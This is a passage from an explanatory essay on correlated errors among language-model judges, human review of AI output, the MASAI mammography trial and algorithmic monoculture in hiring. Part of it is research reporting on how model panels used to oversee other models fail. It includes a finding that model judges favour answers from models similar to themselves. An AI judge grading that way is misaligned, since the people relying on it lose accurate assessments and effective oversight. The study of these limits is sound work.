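| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes, for the full panel of nine models. Panels of five drawn from the same models averaged 1.96 votes, so the last four judges added about a fifth of a vote. The full panel beat the best judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the margin of error, and did clearly worse than the best judge on the other two datasets.

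All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. If the models had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. As a rough check, two independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time (the average for these nine), and whose mistakes divide evenly between the two wrong labels, would be right about 90% of the time when they agree. Nine models in full agreement were therefore about as reliable as two independent judges in agreement, which fits the figure of 2.18.

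Changing the instructions had little effect. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes did little better. Dawid-Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's habits from the pattern of agreement without knowing the right answers, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority. Giving more weight to judges with better records scored 72.2%, even though it used some of the right answers to set the weights. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed about a fifth of the gap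 on a further test but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. These results are what one would expect if most of the panel makes many of the same mistakes, because reweighting the votes can't produce an answer that few of the judges gave.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is weak because no actual panel took part. Each panel was simulated by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each item. These simulated people have no lasting habits or blind spots, so their mistakes can coincide only because of the item itself. Real people who each answered every item would probably look less independent.

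*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a second comparison with humans, this time in forecasting. It reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth 1.2 independent votes. It puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which makes three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 votes. But the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event can lead forecasters to make similar errors even if they reasoned quite differently.

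### Separate votes and different perspectives

None of the nine models saw another's vote, so in one sense they were fully independent. Wright (2024) distinguishes two senses of independence in *The Value of Independence between Experts*. Experts can be independent because each decides for herself instead of deferring to a colleague, or because they bring different skills and knowledge to the question. Ten identical experts who decide separately are independent only in the first sense, and consulting them all is like checking the same evidence ten times.

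Wright also rejects a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that experts' agreement is always more reliable when the experts are more independent, other things being equal. Suppose two pairs of experts assess the same 100 hypotheses, and each expert accepts 50. The first pair both accept 35, of which 30 are true, so their agreement is right 86% of the time. The second pair, who are less independent, both accept those 35 and five more. If the five extra hypotheses are false, their agreement is right 75% of the time, but if all five are true, it is right 87.5% of the time. Dellsén assumed that both groups are equally likely to agree on a truth, so any extra agreement had to be on falsehoods.

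So statistical independence does not guarantee reliability, and an argument for reliability also needs a claim about how the group reasons. Wright claims that a group with more critical viewpoints is more likely to notice what is wrong with a hypothesis. A macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist should catch more errors in an unemployment forecast than three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve. If this is right, the number of companies represented on a panel of models matters less than whether the models approach a question differently. Kohli's results fit this, because each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

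### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after adjusting for company.

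Raw agreement can mislead because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they match in 82% by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the maximum possible excess. Its measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the models' probabilities. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

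Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give each other, because a judge can't mark down a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a version of the test with known answers.

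The models in these studies, and in Kohli's, date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. By Kish's formula, the fifteen models were worth 2.0 independent votes on the easier questions and 2.4 on the harder ones, much like Kohli's nine. Even these models are no longer the newest, but there is no sign in the results that progress has made models more independent.

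*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 models given 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer and voting fails to recover it. If 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. Chen's result shows how much the format matters. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always found the right answer, but when Chen removed the options from 79 questions of the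 same kind and asked for free answers, every model failed on ten of them.

### What an average correlation leaves out

Chen proves that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models in a panel are wrong at once. The two invented panels below, each with three models and 100 questions, show why. In both, each model is wrong on 30 questions and any two models are both wrong on nine, the number expected if their errors were independent.

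| | All three right | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 37 | 36 | 27 | 0 | 73 |
| Panel B | 28 | 63 | 0 | 9 | 91 |

The individual accuracies are identical and every correlation is zero, so the formula gives both panels three effective votes. Yet the majority is right on 73 questions in Panel A and 91 in Panel B. Panel B does better because its overlapping mistakes all fall on the same nine questions, so the majority is wrong only on those. But no method of choosing among its members' answers could be right on those nine, whereas a perfect method could get all 100 right with Panel A.

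Chen recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail on the same problem. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, the result means that an effective number of votes is more a warning sign than a full description of a panel.

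### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by sorting the MNLI items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human labellers disagreed, and calculating how independent judges would perform at each level. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

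This answers only part of the objection, because Kohli measured difficulty for people, and a question can be easy for people but hard for every current model. It is hard to distinguish such a question from one that exposes a shared weakness, and an organisation that relies on the panel will get the wrong answer either way. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because replacing some of the models helps only if other models are more likely to answer correctly.

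The official answers may also be wrong, so models that appear to share a mistake may all be right. Kohli's data give this some support. All nine models missed 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of those were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the human labellers had given the panel's answer. In the Colombian test, one of the hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others depended on a document the models had not received.

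Faulty official answers are unlikely to be the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, where models tended to err in the same direction on the same items. An audit marked 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. Kohli's nine judges also did no better on a test with more clear-cut answers. They were worth 1.99 votes when picking the better of two responses to a prompt.

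### The best judge and the average judge

Kohli compares the panel with the best judge, but an organisation may not know which judge that is. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Picking the best judge after seeing the results also slightly overstates its accuracy. For someone with no test results, the fairer comparison is with a model picked at random, and panels do well against that standard. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel. In the Colombian test, the average model was right on 74.6% of the questions, almost ten points below the majority vote, which also beat 11 of the 15 models.

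A panel protects well against choosing a bad model, but an organisation can often get the same protection by checking some answers itself. If it tests each model on 200 cases with known answers, the measured accuracies will typically be off by about three percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out the weakest models, though not to separate the best few, and choosing the second-best model by mistake loses little accuracy. A panel is most useful when known answers are scarce or the kind of case keeps changing.

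The quality of a panel's members matters too, because weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 possible panels of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority was ten points less accurate than the panel's best member on the harder questions and two points less on the easier ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a mixed panel of three beat three separate answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. This supports Condorcet's basic idea, though the gain is small and was not statistically significant on a second set of questions.

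Choosing one model for each question would prevent weaker models from outvoting stronger ones, but it is hard to know which to choose. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to send each question to the most suitable model. It sent every question to the model that was best overall.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Disagreement at least tells an organisation which cases to look at. Shared errors are harder to find, because to the organisation they look the same as correct agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied two models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

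p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%. This share can't exceed 5%, because the better model rejects the other 95%.

This formula requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without one, that some shared errors exist. They asked the models about each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The lender could do this by asking two models, in separate requests, whether a payslip is genuine and whether it is forged.

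The method misses any pair of models that both accept the false statement and consistently reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the verdicts alone cannot distinguish this from agreement on the truth. They tested 15 open-weight models. On three of the four datasets that allowed the check, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check will find fewer errors as models become more consistent, even if they share as many as before.

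A detector trained on the models' internal activity can rank the remaining claims by how suspicious they are. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and around 65% of the time on new kinds of data, where chance would be 50%. Using both models' activity worked no better than using only that of the more informative model.

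### Choosing models that differ

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. Each model's own error rate accounted for about half of these shared errors, and pairing a model with a different one does not change that rate.

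Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by ignoring brands and measuring how differently models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as one would compress files. Two texts that share patterns compress better together than two that don't. They removed the effects of length and character frequency and used what remained as a measure of difference.

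Tieman and Markou then picked panels of five models whose members differed most and gave them questions from ten unrelated tests. Under majority voting, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally capable models. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 instead of 71.6, and had no majority on the rest. Picking the models required no answer key, so an organisation could use the method before it knows how accurate the models are. Removing one error in ten is worthwhile, but the members of these panels are still far from independent. Tieman and Markou suggest that today's models are too similar for any selection to achieve much more.

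### A test that would settle the matter

Most of these studies compare a panel with a model that the researchers picked as best after seeing the answers, and some rely on human opinion to decide what is true. A better test would use a few thousand cases in which other evidence later establishes the truth, such as diagnoses that a biopsy confirms or refutes. Researchers would use half of the cases to choose the best current model and to assemble the most varied panel possible from models of similar accuracy. They would then use the other half to compare that model, the panel of models, and a panel of people who each judged every case.

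If the panel of models clearly beat the chosen model and approached the accuracy expected from independent votes, Condorcet's theorem would be a fair guide to such panels, and the poor results so far would be due to poorly chosen members. If the panel only matched the chosen model again, an organisation would do better to spend its money on one good model and a different kind of check. The human panel would show whether people are more independent than models, which Kohli's simulation could not establish.

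Finding out why models share mistakes would take a second experiment, with equally accurate models trained on different text. If their errors overlapped as much as those of ordinary models, the questions would be the likely cause, and no choice of models would help much. If the errors overlapped less, developers could build models specifically to check one another. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, so this experiment would be much harder to run.

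## Whether a person and a model together decide better than either alone

A second model often repeats the first one's mistakes, so many organisations have a person check the first model's answers instead. Whether this improves the answers depends on how many of the model's mistakes the person corrects and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. Neither number can be measured by testing the model and the person separately.

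### The same reviewer with a better model

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases. A reviewer sees every answer and can change it. She corrects 60% of the model's mistakes and overturns 5% of its right answers. Her employer then installs a model that is right in 96% of cases, and she corrects and overturns its answers at the same rates.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model alone is right | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Pair is right |
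|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 915 |
| New model | 960 | 24 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 936 |

With the old model, the reviewer and the model together are right in 91.5% of cases, 1.5 points better than the model alone. With the new model, the pair is right in 93.6% of cases, which is better than the old pair but 2.4 points worse than the new model alone.

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. The pair's accuracy is

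a + c(1 − a) − wa.

The pair beats the model only if c(1 − a) is greater than wa, so the break-even correction rate is

c = wa / (1 − a).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's mistakes but overturns 5% of its right answers. If the old model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, she spoils 45 right answers, so she must correct more than 45 of its 100 mistakes to improve the result. She corrects 60. If the new model is right in 960 cases, she spoils 48 right answers, so she would make the result worse even if she corrected all 40 mistakes. To help the new model while correcting 60% of its mistakes, she would have to overturn fewer than 2.5% of its right answers.

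Her accuracy when working alone doesn't appear in the formula. Her two rates may change with the model, so the organisation has to measure them again. She might overturn fewer answers once she learns how good the new model is, but then she would probably correct fewer mistakes too. The formula may also leave out reasons to keep her, for example if most of the answers she reverses are refusals and a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval.

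### Hundreds of experiments and two benchmarks

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Their October 2026 analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences in performance) from 420 papers. They divided each difference by the typical spread of scores to put speed, accuracy and quality on one scale.

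People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of those without it. But only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. In those studies, the pairs did worse by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

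A person can do better with a model's help and still do worse than the model alone, like the dermatologist in the earlier skin-image example. A company that measures only how much AI helps its staff would count this as a success. Most of the experiments could not have detected this shortfall because they never tested the model alone.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same pattern in older systems, most of which were not generative. Across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. The pair outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

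Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 bird images, so people working with it must have corrected at least 17 of them (63%) to reach 90%, and more if they rejected any of its right answers.

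Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, as in the reviewer example. A weak model makes more mistakes for a reviewer to correct and gives fewer right answers for the reviewer to wrongly change, so the same reviewer would help a weak model more than a strong one.

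The 2026 analysis doesn't clearly repeat the encouraging half of the pattern. Pairs did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, the pair must beat that person's own score to do better than either alone.

### Giving the person only some of the cases

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but with so few experiments the true figure could easily have been a loss. With more evidence by 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs that divided the work did better against both benchmarks.

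In the reviewer example, suppose the new model is least confident about 100 of its 1,000 answers, and these include 30 of its 40 mistakes. If the reviewer sees only those 100, at her usual rates she corrects 18 mistakes and spoils three or four right answers. The pair is right in about 97.5% of cases, compared with 96% for the model alone and 93.6% when she reviews everything. The model is right on only 70% of the cases she sees, so her break-even correction rate falls from 120% to about 12%. The improvement depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, and on her doing as well on hard cases as on ordinary ones.

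Vaccaro and colleagues describe their finding about divided work as exploratory. In the comparison with the better of the person and the model alone, a difference this large had a 3.1% probability of arising by chance. They tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two such results would be unsurprising even if none of the features mattered. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

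### How far to trust the averages

Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. If how people review a model's output has changed little, stronger models would make it harder for a person and a model together to beat the model alone.

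AI agents did most of the analysis, including choosing the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked a separate 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the extracted results. The researchers accept that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so the model's check is only partial.

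The benchmark is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because picking the better of two scores once the results are known tends to overstate how good the better one is, as with the best judge on Kohli's panel. This could explain some of the loss when the person and the AI are about equally good, but it could hardly explain a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

A more serious objection is that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. In the typical study, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback.

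Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse by 0.31 than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs did better by 0.30, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. People may be able to use an explanation only after they have seen how often explanations of that kind accompany wrong answers. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so another difference between them may have produced this result.

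Even if feedback helps, many workplaces can't provide it. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted but never whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a reviewer there could work for years without discovering which of her refusals were mistakes.

### When shared errors rule out a gain

Some pairs may be unable to do better together than either could alone, however skilfully someone combines their answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a theorem about a person and a model who separately answer the same yes-or-no questions and state their confidence. A rule then chooses the team's answer from the two answers and confidence levels. When the two agree, the rule has only one answer to choose, so any gain has to come from their disagreements.

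Suppose the person is wrong in 25% of cases and the model in 20%. The last column below gives the share of disagreements that the rule must settle correctly to match the model's accuracy.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the person wrong | Only the model wrong | Accuracy with perfect choices | Needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 15% | 95% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 15.4% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 84.6% | 68% |

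When the person's and the model's errors are more correlated, the two disagree less often, so there are fewer chances to gain by choosing between their answers. In this example, the model is also right in a larger share of those disagreements. At about 0.87, the highest correlation these error rates allow, the person is wrong whenever the model is, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat the model.

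Under the theorem, gains become impossible once the correlation reaches some threshold, which may be below the maximum. Guo and colleagues assume that confidence follows a standard bell-curve model. As the correlation rises in that model, both judges are unsure in a larger share of their disagreements, so their confidence is a worse guide to who is right. Once confidence no longer settles enough of the disagreements correctly, no rule of this kind can beat the better judge.

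The paper's figures for the error correlation threshold are less dependable. It puts the threshold at 0.8 for two judges who are each right 80% of the time, meaning they can gain from combining their judgments only if their error correlation is lower than that. But this figure relies on an approximation that holds only for judges barely better than chance. At 80% accuracy, the paper's own formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Equally accurate judges also need to settle only slightly more than half of their disagreements correctly to gain, and even weak confidence signals might be enough for that. The argument is more convincing when one judge is clearly more accurate than the other.

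Guo and colleagues also paired people with image classifiers, in 4,000 combinations. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues say that gains are well documented when a formula combines independent judgments. If so, the losses in the meta-analyses may come more from how people handle advice than from a lack of useful disagreement.

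The theorem doesn't cover discussion that leads to a new answer. A radiologist who looks again at a spot the software marked and notices something she had missed is doing more than choosing between two fixed answers.

### A trial of a whole screening procedure

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared ordinary breast screening with screening in which radiologists had AI support. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second can see the first's assessment.

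Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the images without them. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

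The scores directed the second reader's time to the women most likely to have cancer, as the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång and colleagues also meant the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. They were trying to make use of automation bias, which is usually a fault in an overseer. The false-positive rate did not rise, though they warn that over-reliance could grow as radiologists come to trust the software.

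Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and ordinary screening found 262, in groups of almost equal size. False positives were nearly the same, at 772 with AI support and 765 without it. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

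The advantage in cancers found was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better, partly because they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. This would fit Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback, although the rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

### Why cancers found between screenings were the main outcome

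A screening procedure that finds more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some cancers would never have caused harm, and treating them harms the patient. Screening results also can't show which cancers the radiologists missed, because women whose mammograms look normal don't have biopsies.

The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. They also provide the independent check that the benefit-advance scheme lacked, because a missed tumour eventually causes symptoms whatever the software and the radiologist concluded. The check is imperfect because some interval cancers grow quickly and weren't visible earlier. In past studies, only about 20–30% of interval cancers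 showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
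| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

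Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Unless this difference is due to chance, the additional cancers would otherwise have been found later or never. Most of the extra cancers found at screening were small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Earlier detection is therefore a good explanation for much of the difference. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

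### What a non-inferiority trial can show

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support than with two radiologists (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result in absolute terms, as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI support, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

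MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers chose a margin of 20%, taking into account how much reading the new procedure would save. At the ordinary group's rate, 20% is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the procedure passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The data can't determine the right margin, which depends on how many later diagnoses a health service would accept in return for nearly halving its radiologists' reading.

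Passing this test doesn't show that the new procedure prevents interval cancers, or that the two procedures are equally good. Lund University's headline mentions "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). By a standard calculation, a trial would need well over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

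Still, the trial gives good evidence that this procedure can save a lot of work without a large increase in interval cancers. It is weaker evidence about other hospitals, because all the readings were done at one site with one version of the software, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The trial also can't show whether the scores, the marks or the new allocation of readers did most to improve detection, because it tested them together.

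### The missing comparison

MASAI had no group in which software alone made the decisions, so it could not show whether radiologists using the software decided better than the software would have by itself.

Hernström and colleagues see a sign that radiologists working with the software decided better than the software would have alone. The software flagged 655 women as at especially high risk, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. If the software had recalled the other 400 and none had cancer, false positives would have risen by about half. But a hospital that let software decide could set a stricter threshold. The recall figure alone also doesn't show how many of those 400 women later developed cancer.

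In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (range 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This suggests a small benefit from keeping the radiologist, but the ranges overlap and the figures don't include false positives.

The quickest way to learn more would be to run current software on both groups' mammograms, which the MASAI researchers planned to store. They could set the software to recall as many women as the radiologists did and count how many of the known cancers it would have caught. The comparison would be somewhat unfair to the software, because women whom only the software would have recalled never had further tests, and some may have had cancers that nobody has found yet.

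To settle the wider dispute, researchers would need to test a current model on cases whose correct answers become known independently. They would randomly assign cases to a person alone, the model alone, a person who reviews all of the model's answers, or a person who reviews only its least confident answers. Half of the people would learn the correct answers as they worked, for long enough to change their habits. The researchers would report the final accuracy, how many mistakes the reviewers corrected, and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

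If experienced reviewers who received feedback still introduced more errors than they corrected, an organisation would need a reason other than accuracy for having a person review every case. If they improved on the model's accuracy, the losses in the meta-analyses would probably reflect how briefly most participants had worked with AI. If only the reviewers who saw uncertain cases improved on it, the organisation should keep its reviewers but send them far fewer cases, limited to the uncertain ones.

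## Whether everyone should use the same most accurate model

If human reviewers make a model's answers worse, an organisation has a good reason to let the model decide alone. Its competitors may reason the same way and buy the same model. The result is algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or very similar algorithms by many separate decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Recruitment has moved some way towards algorithmic monoculture. By May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies were using algorithms from one supplier, HireVue, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026).

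Critics fear that monoculture, where everyone uses the same model, will lower the overall quality of decisions and shut some people out completely. These concerns need separate answers, because employers could hire worse candidates without shutting more people out completely.

### Two firms and one outstanding candidate

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate algorithm can lower the total quality of hires even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either its own human reviewer or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two reviewers make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and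 the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising the outstanding candidate and ranking her first, and otherwise ranks her last. The algorithm follows the same rule but has an 80% chance of recognising her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
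|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its reviewer | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm that relies on its own reviewer will hire her 60% of the time when it goes first. When it goes second, it will hire her 12% of the time, because the algorithm must have missed her and the reviewer must recognise her (0.2 × 0.6). The average is 36%. If the firm uses the algorithm too, it will hire her 80% of the time when it goes first and never when it goes second, for an average of 40%.

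The algorithm is therefore the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If both had kept their reviewers, she would have been hired 84% of the time, since both reviewers would have overlooked her only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). As in a prisoner's dilemma, the firms' rational choices leave both worse off.

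### When the theorem applies

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is better, on average, than the runner-up on the same ranking. A firm hiring second therefore gains from using a new, independent ranking. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then more likely to remain.

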